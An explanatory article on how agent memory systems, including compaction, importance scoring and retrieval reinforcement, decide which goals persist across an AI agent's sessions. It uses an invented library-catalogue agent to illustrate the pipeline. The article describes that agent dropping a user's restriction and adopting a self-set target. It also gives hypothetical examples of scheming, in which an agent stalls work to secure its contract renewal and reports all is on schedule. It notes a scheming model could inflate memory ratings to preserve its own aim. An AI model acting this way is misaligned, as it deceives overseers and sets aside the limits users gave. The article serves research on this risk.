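# How retrieval, summarization and context compaction select which aims persist in AI agents

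## What does an AI agent carry from one session to the next?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a task, calls a tool such as a web search or a file editor, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. Agents now work on single projects for days or weeks, which produces more text than any model can read at once. The software around the model therefore keeps some of the record, shortens some and discards the rest. Engineers call this software agent memory, and they built it to keep agents competent and affordable. It also affects which aims persist, because an aim from Monday can guide the agent on Friday only if something preserves it.

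### Fixed weights, changing text

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a given text. They normally stay fixed after release. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build up their own library of skills, explains that developers deploy most agents as "frozen" models because continually updating the weights is costly and complicated. A frozen model retains nothing from a conversation by itself. It has only its training and its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once.

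A session is one continuous stretch of an agent's work, after which the program clears or replaces the text in the context window. Anything the agent learns in use must therefore be saved as text or data in a separate memory store that later sessions can read. In *Memento-Skills*, the agent reads a relevant skill from the store, acts on it, and then uses the feedback to rewrite the store, while its weights stay the same.

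Stored text can change an agent's behavior considerably. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a frozen agent kept an external memory of both verdicts on whether its work had succeeded and corrections that arrived afterwards. Running on Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that retrieved from a static collection. It also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats memory as the main place where a deployed agent learns, and warns that an unmanaged store fills with noise and with lessons that do harm once the tasks change. If stored text can improve an agent's methods, it can presumably change its objective too.

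### One agent's week

The catalogue agent is an invented example of an AI agent that works on a county library's records. It combines mechanisms from products that Anthropic and OpenAI documented in 2026, though no single product has all of them.

Suppose a librarian opens a session with an AI agent on Monday morning and types two instructions. The first is to merge duplicate records and move the catalogue into a new database. The second is to leave the rare-book records alone until the curator has checked them. The library also keeps standing rules about date formats and tests in a separate instruction file. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, such a file is usually called CLAUDE.md. Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, and the program loads the file into it.

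By afternoon the context window is filling up. Every database query adds its result to the transcript, and the program sends the whole transcript back to the model at every turn. According to the survey *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), the total cost can grow with the square of the number of turns unless the provider caches the repeated part. Models also become less accurate as their input gets longer, even when it still contains everything they need. Several current Claude models can read a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so their windows take longer to fill.

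So the program uses context compaction, which replaces the long working history with a shorter version, usually a summary. The model or program that writes the shorter version is called the compactor. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Compaction*, as of May 2026, the model writes a summary when the system detects that the input has passed a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default. The agent continues from that summary, and on later requests the system drops every message that came before it.

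The default prompt for that summary instructs the model to write down anything that would help it continue making progress on the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt contains no instruction to include limits on how the agent may do the work, but developers can replace it with their own.

For the catalogue agent, the compactor keeps the main task and drops several hundred query results. The librarian typed the rule about rare books only once, five hours earlier, and the compactor rewrites it as "rare books: waiting for curator". This is accurate, but it now reads as a status update instead of a prohibition.

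Standing rules in the instruction file are more likely to survive compaction, because Claude Code rereads that file from disk afterward. Instructions that a person gave only in conversation can be lost, and Anthropic advises users to add any lost ones to the file. Claude Code also rereads up to five files from the session, choosing the most recently modified. Users can specify what the summary should focus on. Otherwise, it keeps what Anthropic says the automatic pass "guesses is important".

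*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a compactor has to predict what the agent will need before anyone knows what the agent will do next. Most of the failures it identifies were omissions, but in one real case the summary changed an instruction. The agent was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary called for removing them from both, the agent complied, and the tests failed. Nothing flagged the mistake during compaction, since every later step followed sensibly from the corrupted summary.

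Before Monday's session ends, the catalogue agent writes notes into its memory store. Real agents have a standing prompt to do this. The one in Anthropic's *Memory tool* includes the warning "Your context window might be reset at any moment". Selection begins when the agent writes these notes. Claude Code saves four kinds: notes on the user, corrections and approved approaches, ongoing work, and where to find outside information. It skips anything the model could work out from the code, and the model judges whether each item would be useful in a future conversation.

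The catalogue agent writes forty notes. One copies the status line about rare books. Another is about the library's nightly error report, which turns red above fifty errors. The agent had spent an hour on Monday getting the report back to green, and it wrote "keep nightly report under fifty", which nobody had asked it to do.

Tuesday's session starts with a fresh context window containing the instruction file and an index of the notes. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index, whichever comes first, and leaves the detailed notes on disk until the model opens them. Retrieval means choosing entries from the store and placing them in the context window. Some systems guide it with an importance score, which the model itself usually assigns to rate how much a memory matters. The catalogue agent opens three notes, including the one on the nightly report, because a new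 report arrived overnight. The other thirty-seven stay in the store, where a later session could still use them. *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* similarly distinguishes lossy steps, which destroy information, from recoverable ones, which leave a path back to the original.

By Thursday the index has nearly reached its limit, so Claude Code reminds the model to shorten it and to merge or drop stale entries. Nothing has happened with the rare books since Monday, so the agent cuts the line about them. It keeps the six entries on the nightly report.

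On Friday it reviews those six and adds a reflection, a general conclusion that an agent draws from several memories and stores as a new one. The reflection reads: "This library cares most about a clean nightly report."

OpenAI's coding agent Codex can turn past conversations into memory files in the background. Users had to switch this feature on as of May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. By default, a memory that goes unused for 30 days can no longer be consolidated, so using a memory keeps it eligible for longer. Codex also keeps at most 256 recent raw memories for consolidation by default, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, which also describes the 30-day limit. OpenAI advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in checked-in documents and to treat memories as a helpful supplement.

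This sequence of writing, scoring, storing, retrieving and summarizing is called the memory pipeline. In this invented week, it lost the librarian's restriction and promoted a target that the agent had set for itself. The outcome could easily have been different if the librarian had put the restriction in the instruction file or if the report had stayed green.

A person could have caught the change by reading the notes, which Claude Code stores as plain text. OpenAI's compaction service instead produces an encrypted item, which the company describes as opaque and not meant for people to interpret.

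### Aims, stray aims and scheming

The catalogue agent provides an example of each relevant kind of objective. The last two rows go beyond what it did that week.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Any stated or implied objective that guides what an agent does, whether or not anyone assigned it | Move the catalogue into the new database |
| Side constraint | An instruction about how the agent may do a task, as distinct from what the task is | Leave the rare-book records alone until the curator has checked them |
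| Stray aim | An aim that neither the developer nor the user gave the agent | Keep the nightly report under fifty errors |
| Beyond-episode goal | A goal about outcomes after the current session or training episode has ended | Make sure the library still employs the agent next year |
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing to cooperate | Leave duplicates in place so that the library renews the contract, and report that all is on schedule |

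A stray aim may be harmless. The library's staff might be pleased with a tidy report, and trouble starts only if the agent finds that the easiest way to lower the error count is to stop logging errors. Not every beyond-episode goal is stray, since a librarian could reasonably ask for a catalogue that next year's staff will find easy to maintain. Scheming also requires that the goal conflict with what developers and users want and that the agent hide it.

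An agent can carry out a three-week scheme only if the goal is still present in the third week. Either the model's weights produce the goal again in every session, or the memory pipeline carries it from one session to the next.

### How small differences add up

Selection, as used here, happens whenever some kinds of items are kept more often than others and the difference accumulates over repeated steps, even if no one intends the result.

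The retention rate is the share of items of a given kind that are still present after a memory step. If that rate is *r* and each step acts independently, the share left after *n* steps is *rⁿ*. For example, if the rate is 0.9 for notes about the nightly report and 0.7 for notes about restrictions, a report note is about 1.3 times as likely to be present after one step, a difference that a person reading one summary would hardly notice. After ten steps, about 35 percent of the report notes and 3 percent of the restriction notes remain, a ratio of about twelve to one. These rates are made up, and the formula leaves out rewriting and copying, both of which happened to the catalogue agent's notes. If the two rates were equal, notes would still be lost, but both kinds would be lost equally fast.

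What engineers measure matters as well. *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* writes *C* for the full context and *C̃* for the compressed one, and defines retention as

*R* = Perf(*C̃*) / Perf(*C*),

the fraction of task performance that survives compression. The design goal is to compress as far as possible without losing performance. This *R* is a different quantity from the retention rate of a kind of item, and the two can come apart. A summary that omits the rare-books rule might score a perfect *R*, because the rule contributes nothing to moving records and may even slow the work down. A team that tuned its compactor on *R* alone could end up selecting against side constraints without ever deciding to.

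### Three things that can persist

When an aim reappears in a later session, it may have got there in one of three ways.

The simplest thing an agent can carry from one session to the next is an aim written in memory, such as "keep nightly report under fifty". In a later session, the agent reads the note and may act on it, but it doesn't have to, since Anthropic says that Claude treats both the instruction file and its own notes as context, "not enforced configuration". A person's rule and a target the agent invented therefore reach the model in much the same form, as text to take into account.

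A stored fact can also carry an aim into the next session without stating any objective. If the store holds the sentence "The director reads the nightly report and reviews the contract in June," a model that reads it could conclude that the report deserves special care and arrive at the stray aim again by itself. Someone searching the store for suspicious goals would probably pass over the sentence, which is the sort of detail about ongoing work that a memory system is meant to keep.

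The third is a disposition in the weights that recreates the aim without any memory. If training rewarded a model for turning failing checks into passing ones, it may try to fix whatever is reported as failing. Deleting the notes would then achieve little, because the next failure report would bring the aim back.

Two tests would help show whether an aim comes from the model or from its stored memory. The first is to empty the memory store and give the same model the same work. If the aim returns, the weights and the situation are enough to produce it. The second is to keep the store and change the model. If the new model takes up an aim that it does not develop with an empty store, the aim comes from the memory, either as a stated goal or as a fact that suggests one. Some cases are likely to be mixed. A model's disposition might lead it to write a note about the aim, and the note might then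 make it act on the aim sooner and more firmly in later sessions.

Memory filters can act directly only on what is in the store. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone whether they remove stray aims or strengthen them, and OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a developer guide since archived by the company, offers support for both answers. It says that trimming and summaries stop "yesterday's plan" from overriding today's request, and that summaries can correct or leave out earlier mistakes. If that is the usual effect, a target that nobody assigned should fade within a few sessions. But the guide also warns that a summary may drop subtle constraints, and that a bad fact, once included, can distort the agent's later behavior. A stray aim that the agent has already worked on is also more likely to be kept, because the work produces results and next steps, which the default summary prompt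 requests. There is even an argument that misaligned values could spread through memory. Much depends on whether a stray aim survives a typical memory step more often or less often than the assigned task and its side constraints.

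## How does an agent decide what is worth remembering?

The first step in memory is writing, which agents handle in two main ways. Some store everything and attach a score that affects what is retrieved later. Others let the model choose what to save. The usual reference points are two research systems from 2023, Generative Agents and MemGPT. Newer designs have followed, but they are easier to understand if you know how these two work.

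### Rating memories from 1 to 10

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town of 25 characters, all run by gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. A program recorded everything a character perceived, planned or concluded in a list called the memory stream. The stream outgrew the context window, so the program needed a rule for choosing which memories to include in the model's prompt.

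Part of that rule was an importance score. Each time the program added a memory, it prompted the model to "rate the likely poignancy of the following piece of memory" from 1, "purely mundane", to 10, "extremely poignant". The prompt gave brushing teeth and making the bed as low-end examples, and a break-up and a college acceptance as high-end ones. The model gave cleaning up the room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. The program stored the score with the memory and never had the model rate it again, which is why *MEMOIR* (2026), a paper that proposes an alternative, calls this term static.

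Two other numbers enter when the program retrieves memories. Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory, which leaves about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The program rescales all three numbers to run from 0 to 1 and adds them:

score = *α*₁ · recency + *α*₂ · importance + *α*₃ · relevance

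Park and colleagues set every *α* to 1. The highest-scoring memories that fit go into the context window.

Suppose the catalogue agent used this formula while moving a batch of records and had room for one more memory. One candidate is a task note about the date formats in that batch. The other is the target the agent set for itself, "keep nightly report under fifty", which has little to do with the batch.

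| Note | Importance | Relevance | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date formats in this batch | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Nightly report, if the agent rated it 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Nightly report, if the agent rated it 10 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

The rating alone decides which note is retrieved. The importance column here is the rating divided by ten, so a 9 would produce a tie. The actual formula rescales the scores so that the lowest in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which makes the value of a rating depend on the other ratings in the store. If they all fall between 2 and 5, a 5 earns the full point. Catalogue work is mundane compared with a break-up, so an agent like this one would probably have a narrow range of ratings, and small differences between them would have a large effect on the score.

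The result also depends on the weights. LangChain, a software library for building agents, includes a version of the design called *GenerativeAgentMemory*, which gives importance a default weight of 0.15. If the other two weights stayed at 1, the nightly report would score 1.35 even with a rating of 10, while the task note would score about 1.85. At that rating, the report would outscore the task note only if the importance weight exceeded about 0.86. In *Learn to Memorize*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) object to setting such weights by hand because the best values differ from task to task. They train a small network to choose the weights for each pairing of a situation and a memory.

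Papers disagree about how widely this design is still used. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use the three-part score. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) says that production systems rank memories by similarity alone or by recency alone, in which case a model's rating has no influence. The first paper may be describing mainly research systems and the second commercial ones.

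### MemGPT's self-edited memory

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) gives the model control over its own memory. The design is based on paging, in which an operating system moves data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. The main context is the text the model can currently read, and the external context is everything else.

The main context has three parts. The system instructions are fixed. The working context is a size-limited block of notes that only the model's function calls can change. The third part is a queue of recent messages that begins with a summary of older ones. Two databases sit outside the context window. Recall storage holds the full log of messages, and archival storage holds text of any length that the model puts there.

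The process runs as follows:

1. A new message joins the queue, and the program copies it to recall storage.
2. When the main context reaches a warning level, such as 70 percent full, the program inserts a message about "memory pressure". The model can respond by copying what it considers important into the working context or archival storage.
3. When the window is full, the program evicts a block of old messages, for example half a window's worth. It combines them with the existing summary to produce a new one.
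4. The evicted messages remain in recall storage, where the model can search for them later.

The model edits or searches its memory by writing a function call. The program checks the call, runs it, and returns the result or an error message. The model can also request another turn immediately, so it can run several searches in a row before answering.

GPT-4 correctly answered 92.5 percent of questions about earlier conversations with MemGPT, compared with 32.1 percent when it had only a lossy summary. Although MemGPT kept the originals, the model did not always read them. In a test with a large collection of documents, it often stopped paging through the search results before reaching the end.

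The memory-pressure warning is the critical moment for aims. Packer and colleagues describe the model as revising its main context to reflect "its evolving understanding of its current objectives and responsibilities". A statement of the agent's aims therefore belongs in the working context, where it needs no retrieval because the model reads that context every time it runs.

The warning's wording matters too. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026), a recent comparison of memory methods, used a MemGPT-style warning whose instruction begins "Save anything you will need later". What an agent will need depends on its aims. A catalogue agent trying to produce a clean nightly report would need error counts and past fixes, while one that was only moving records would not. The agent's aims have less influence under the poignancy scale, because it rates emotional weight and doesn't mention the agent's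 plans.

### Memory tools and trained managers

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* argues that MemGPT's lasting contribution is the principle that an agent manages its own memory, and finds the same principle in the CLAUDE.md-style files of coding agents. Many current designs don't use a numerical score to decide what to keep. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one memory file, MEMORY.md, which tell the agent to record "significant events, thoughts, decisions, opinions, lessons learned" and to review its daily notes and move whatever is worth keeping into the file. The instruction to save opinions gives the agent wide freedom to choose which of its own views persist.

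Other developers specify the contents more precisely. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary computer software and has a note tool with six categories: facts, constraints, decisions, corrections, precautions and checkpoints. The program stores these notes separately from the summary of the agent's history. A category for constraints might well have preserved the librarian's rule about rare books.

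*AdaMem* (2026) gives an agent written policies describing what a particular user wants it to remember in each setting. Average accuracy on later questions was 84.35 percent, compared with 80.0 percent for Mem0, an existing memory system, and the memory store was about 9 percent smaller. But improving the text of a policy did not reliably make the agent more selective about what it stored, so a clear instruction about what to leave out may have less effect than its author expects.

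Mem0 follows a routine that many systems share. It looks up stored entries similar to a new piece of information and prompts a model to add, update, delete or do nothing (*Toward Efficient Agents*, 2026). In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make this choice by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. In their example, a user adopts a dog named Buddy and later mentions adopting another named Scout. An untrained model treated this as a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy, while the trained model merged the two facts into a single entry.

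During training, the manager changed the store, and then a separate model with frozen weights used the store to answer a question. The manager earned a reward if the answer exactly matched the correct one. The training set had only 152 questions. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, an AI judge gave the full system, which included a trained answering model, 62.7 out of 100, compared with 45.7 for Mem0. A version that learned by imitating GPT-5 scored 58.8, so most of the improvement did not require reinforcement learning.

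This reward gives a manager no credit for keeping a side constraint or a stray aim unless a later question depends on it. In effect, whoever writes the training questions decides what the manager learns to keep, much as the choice of test determines what a compactor learns to preserve.

In other systems, the model that performs the task also learns to manage its memory. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes one called AgeMem, which is trained to store, retrieve, update, summarize and discard information as well as do the task. It learned to summarize results before its context filled up and to discard records that added nothing new. The survey warns that learned forgetting could delete safety-critical information, and that an agent's reasons for a particular memory action are hard to explain. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) says the field is moving from hand-written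 rules toward memory systems trained end to end with reinforcement learning.

Some of these systems cannot carry an aim across sessions. *AtomMem* (2026) trains an agent to manage its memory but resets the contents for each task, so only the behavior learned in its weights persists. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) keeps files from one session to the next, but a trained manager maintains them for a separate task agent that does not change. Because one model picks the memories and another acts on them, the agent selects its own memories only in a loose sense.

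*MEMOIR* drops the initial rating. It treats importance as a running statistic, which the system updates based on which memories contribute to the agent's output. Under this rule, a single very high rating can't keep an aim in memory, though an aim that the agent keeps acting on would presumably persist.

### Experiments on adding and deleting

Saving more memories does not always help an agent. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this on three agents that ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, another planned routes for a self-driving car, and a third identified attacks on computer networks. Each agent could look up its past attempts at similar tasks. The researchers varied the rule for saving new attempts and measured each agent's success rate.

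| Rule for adding attempts | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the starting set | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add what passes a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Adding everything was worse than adding nothing for all three agents, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following". When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce a similar output, mistakes included. If the program then stores that output too, the mistake can spread to further tasks.

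Deletion depended even more on the quality of the judge. One rule removed attempts that had led to poor results when the agent reused them. This raised success on network attacks from 63.3 to 67.7 percent when the judge checked against correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7 to 53.1 percent when the judge was a language model, which sometimes threw out useful examples. A combined rule also removed rarely used attempts. With it, the health-records agent succeeded 42.9 percent of the time with 248 stored attempts, compared with 38.9 percent with 1,012 when nothing was deleted.

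These experiments tracked errors, but a stray aim is not necessarily an error. A filter of this kind would remove a stray aim only if the aim made the agent fail by the judge's standard. The catalogue agent worked on the nightly report for an hour and ended with a green report, so a judge that looked only at that outcome would approve the record for storage.

Checking whether a memory is true leaves a similar gap. In *ConsistencyGate* (2026), a model rates each proposed memory five times on how well the source text supports it. By default, the system admits the memory only if the average rating is at least 0.7. This should stop many invented facts, but an accurate note about what the agent has been trying to do could easily pass.

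### Do a model's values choose its memories?

If a model rates its own memories, a preference could sustain itself. The model would give high ratings to notes about what it prefers, the program would retrieve those notes more often, and the model would keep acting on the preference. The retrieval formula permits this, as the nightly-report example shows, but whether it happens depends on what the ratings measure.

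Even small differences in what an agent saves can change its later choices. In one experiment in *The Memory Trap* (2026), Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 chose between two poems, one of them by the user. It never picked the user's poem in 40 trials without memory, but picked it in 26 of 40 with a stored note about an earlier interaction. One of the notes recorded only that the user had stopped showing people their knitting after feeling picked apart, with no instruction to flatter anyone.

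The usual reply to the self-selection argument is that ratings mostly reflect ordinary salience, either emotional or practical. The original prompt supports this reply, since it calls for a rating of poignancy and the version printed in the paper includes nothing about the agent's goals. Under that prompt, a target for error counts would probably score near the bottom. *UXAgent* (2025), a system that simulates people testing websites, uses importance ratings to favor details that matter for the task, such as product listings and prices. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) found that when GPT-4o rated 22 memories of a person whose background it had been given, its ratings fell within one standard deviation of those from 73 human raters. This suggests that GPT-4o's ratings were not unusual, though the standard is fairly loose if the human raters disagreed widely.

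However, salience is a poor guide to later usefulness. *MemSIF* (Luo, Xu and Yang, 2026) had GPT-4o score the salience of remarks from long conversations without showing it the questions that would come later. In 41.55 percent of the cases where a remark proved critical to answering a question, GPT-4o had given it less than the top score. GPT-4o saw only each remark and the two before it, so an agent with more context might do better.

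Luo and colleagues also simulated a memory that kept only the top-rated remarks, and about half of the needed facts became unrecoverable. This result is hard to interpret because the loss was still 49 percent when the memory could keep eight remarks per question, which should have been enough room for nearly all of the 146 facts that the 100 questions depended on. Something other than the ratings probably contributed to the loss.

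A more basic problem is that models do not rate importance consistently. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compared what models rated as important with what they kept in summaries. Thirteen models summarized technical texts and meeting transcripts at lengths from 10 to 200 words, and the researchers assumed that the shorter summaries kept what each model treated as most important. They also asked models to rate the importance of each topic from 1 to 5, and repeated this five times with the topics in a different order.

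The direct ratings correlated only moderately from one attempt to the next, at 0.45 on average, with a range from 0.20 for the open model OLMo to 0.76 for GPT-4o. The pattern of what the models kept was almost perfectly stable, at 0.98, but this somewhat overstates their consistency because a baseline that picked sentences at random scored 0.92 on the same measure. A stricter, claim-by-claim comparison still found substantial agreement between repeated summaries, at roughly 0.75 to 0.80. Ratings and behavior correlated at just 0.33 on average, so a model's ratings were a weak guide to what it would keep. The models date from 2024 or earlier and were not rating their own experiences, but the gap between ratings and behavior is large enough to make a single rating look unreliable.

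Unreliable ratings make it harder for a model to favor one aim systematically, but an aim can still gain an advantage by chance because the Generative Agents design rates each memory once and never revises the rating. Suppose each note about the nightly report has a one-in-ten chance of receiving a 10 by luck. If the agent writes six such notes and the ratings are independent, the chance that at least one gets a 10 is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent.

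There is better evidence that stated purposes shape what a model keeps. *Use and Disuse* (2026) tested a memory system that consolidates its records whenever the agent completes an intention. Removing both the explicit record of intentions and the instructions about what to retain for each one cut the system's score on interleaved tasks from 88.7 to 65.6 percent. Some of that drop came from answering and grading, so it overstates the effect on memory. Designers' priorities also matter. *SF-AMS* (2026) combines the model's judgment of importance with preset bonuses for particular kinds of content.

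Training can also change which topics a model tends to bring up. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) found that training after the initial learning phase made models mention some topics more often, such as renewable energy, and others less often, such as alternative economic systems. If the same tendencies affect the notes a model takes, some of them would enter its memory without any intention to preserve them.

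None of these experiments compared two versions of a model that differed only in a hidden aim. A direct test would give both versions the same memories, matched for emotional weight and usefulness to the task, and check whether the version with the aim favored memories related to it. Because ratings and behavior diverge, the test should also reduce the space for notes and record what each version keeps. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) uses a similar method, shortening models' answers on contested topics to see which arguments the models treat as most important.

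For numerical ratings, the salience explanation currently has more support. The self-selection argument is stronger for free-form notes, where the agent is told to save whatever will be useful and its current aims define what counts as useful. A scheming model could use either method to preserve its own aim, since it could give that aim a rating of 10. But anyone who read the store would find it odd for a dull note about error reports to have the same rating as a break-up, while the same note would seem like normal, diligent work in a working file.

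## Do often-retrieved memories crowd out the rest?

A stored note affects an agent only when it is retrieved into the context window. Many memory systems record each retrieval and use that record to make the note easier to retrieve next time. Engineers often design them this way on purpose, since a memory that helped recently is likely to help again. But this feedback could also let a few notes take up most of the available space because they were retrieved more often early on.

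### Retrieval resets the clock

Generative Agents records when each memory was created and when it was last accessed. A memory's recency score depends on the time since its last access, so the score falls to about 0.03 after thirty days without use, but a single retrieval restores it to 1, however old the memory is. LangChain's version of the design requires a retriever with the same rule, and according to LangChain's guide to that retriever, frequently accessed objects score higher as a result.

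Suppose the catalogue agent worked under this scoring rule for a month. It reads "keep nightly report under fifty" every day but hasn't retrieved the librarian's rule about rare books since Monday of the first week. If both notes have the same importance and the program doesn't rescale the scores, the rare-books rule scores 0.86 points lower on recency (0.03, compared with 0.89 for a note read the day before). Relevance runs from 0 to 1, so the rare-books rule can score higher overall only if its relevance to the task is close to 1 and the nightly-report note's is close to 0. After one week, the recency gap would have been 0.46.

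Rescaling can widen the gap in recency scores over short periods. Park and colleagues analyzed their town over two game days, in which an unused memory's recency score falls only from 1 to 0.79. After rescaling, however, the scores of the least and most recently used memories differ by 1.

This kind of recency depends only on the latest retrieval, so a note the agent has used every day for a year has no advantage over one it first used yesterday.

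### Rules that count every use

*MemoryBank* takes the number of uses into account. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, gave a companion chatbot a simplified version of the forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described in the nineteenth century:

*R* = e^(−*t*/*S*)

Here *R* is retention, *t* is the time since the last recall and *S* is the memory's strength. Strength starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to *S* and resets *t* to 0, so the memory becomes fresh again and fades more slowly from then on.

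An older formula comes from ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition that John Anderson and colleagues developed. It gives each memory a base-level activation:

*B* = ln(*t*₁⁻ᵈ + *t*₂⁻ᵈ + … + *t*ₙ⁻ᵈ)

Each *t* is the time since one past use, and *d* is a decay rate, usually 0.5. Every use adds a term that shrinks with age but never reaches zero. A memory with higher activation is easier to recall.

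The three rules give different results for the same history. In the example below, the agent wrote all three notes thirty days ago. Time is in days for *MemoryBank* and ACT-R.

| Use since writing | Generative Agents recency | *MemoryBank* retention | ACT-R activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.03 | Almost 0 | −1.7 |
| Once, yesterday | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.2 |
| Every day until yesterday | 0.89 | 0.97 | 2.3 |

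If the agent then ignored the daily note for another thirty days, its recency score in Generative Agents would fall to 0.02. Its MemoryBank retention would still be 0.36, and its ACT-R activation would be 1.5, higher than that of the note used once yesterday. Under the MemoryBank and ACT-R rules, an aim can keep an advantage long after the agent stops acting on it.

*MemoryBank* keeps memories longer when they are recalled more often, but it ranks them for retrieval by similarity to the conversation. Zhong and colleagues call their forgetting rule exploratory and highly simplified. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) adopts the rule, counts time in days, and deletes memories whose retention falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, the system would delete a memory three days after its creation if it was never recalled. A memory recalled nine times would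 last thirty days after its last recall.

Other systems reduce the effect of repeated use. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), a memory's strength grows with the logarithm of its access count, so the first retrieval adds about seventy times as much as the hundredth. *MemX* (2026), a memory system for personal assistants, also uses a logarithm and gives frequency a weight of only 0.05. A hundred retrievals add about 0.02 to a memory's score, while having been last retrieved today rather than thirty days ago adds 0.125.

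### Early accidents in a Pólya urn

The simplest model of this kind of reinforcement is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same color. The color just drawn is then more likely to come up on the next draw.

Let red stand for the nightly-report note and black for an equally relevant note about date formats. A run might begin as follows:

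| Retrieval | Note drawn | Balls afterward (red : black) | Chance of red next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nightly report | 2 : 1 | 67% |
| 2 | Nightly report | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| 3 | Nightly report | 4 : 1 | 80% |

The notes started equal, and the first three draws will all be red a quarter of the time. After those three reds, though, the date-formats note has only a 1 in 16 chance of ending up with the larger long-run share. The shares eventually settle, but where they settle depends heavily on the first few draws. Over 100 draws from a new urn, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely, so about 22 percent of the time one note gets at least 90 of them. If each draw were an independent coin toss, that would practically never happen.

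An urn that starts with ten balls of each color is much more stable. After three reds, it has 13 red and 10 black balls, so the chance of another red is 57 percent. Strong differences in relevance have a similar effect, because the advantage from a few retrievals is then too small to decide which note the program chooses.

Real retrieval can also exclude a memory more completely than the urn does. The urn always leaves the rarer color some chance of being drawn, but a program that takes only the highest-scoring memories can omit a note every time because it scores slightly lower than the others. The omitted note stays intact, whereas in people, recalling one thing can make related things harder to recall.

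### How unequal is retrieval in practice?

Two papers from October 2026 measured this directly. Both found that a small group of memories gets a large share of use, but neither found that the feedback loop was the main reason.

In *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) had agents move through artificial networks of connected states and remember what they encountered. The top 10 percent of memories accounted for 43.8 percent of access when a language model chose the moves and 47.7 percent when the moves were random, so the concentration did not depend on the model's preferences.

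They also compared retrieval rules for an agent that moved at random. The results below are for a network in which a few states have many connections. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, running from 0, when every memory gets equal use, toward 1, when a single memory gets all of it.

| Retrieval rule | Gini coefficient | Most-used memory relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.35 | 5 times |
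| No preference for recent or frequent use | 0.60 | 17 times |
| Favor recent use | 0.58 | 17 times |
| Favor frequent use | 0.63 | 38 times |

Most of the increase in overall inequality came from adding retrieval. A preference for frequently used memories added little to the Gini coefficient, but it more than doubled the lead of the most-used memory. This matters because a single memory is enough to carry an aim. However, each figure comes from a single run, and some of the inequality reflects how often the agent passed through each state.

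Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, studied teams of agents that answered questions, wrote code and solved planning problems. Across twelve combinations of team design and task, the most-used 10 percent of memories received between 21.1 and 62.0 percent of all uses. The program ranked memories by similarity to the current situation and gave no bonus for past use, so some memories were probably just relevant to more tasks than others.

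On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the memory stores grew to between 1,367 and 4,960 entries, and the agents only ever used 40 to 63 percent of them. On the coding tasks, the stores held fewer than 300 entries, and the agents used more than 90 percent of them.

The age of memories when the agents used them is a clue to whether early entries gained a lasting advantage. The median age was between 4.2 and 15.8 percent of the full task sequence. It would have been about 19 percent if the agents had picked evenly from a steadily growing store, and about 50 percent if they had used only a few entries from the very start. The agents therefore leaned toward newer memories, perhaps because similar tasks came close together or because the system retired older entries that had stopped helping.

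### Copies matter more than reading

An agent often writes a note after using a memory, and the note may repeat that memory. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, separated the effects of reading and writing. They gave four memory systems an outdated answer to each of 190 questions. Each system stored the answer once in the first condition, also retrieved it six times in the second, and wrote a new version after every retrieval in the third.

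The old answer's share of later search results stayed essentially the same when the systems only read it, but rose sharply in all four systems when they also wrote new versions of it. The copies added no new evidence but took up more places in the results. They kept those places after the researchers added a verified correction, and the old answer's share stayed nearly flat over thirty more searches.

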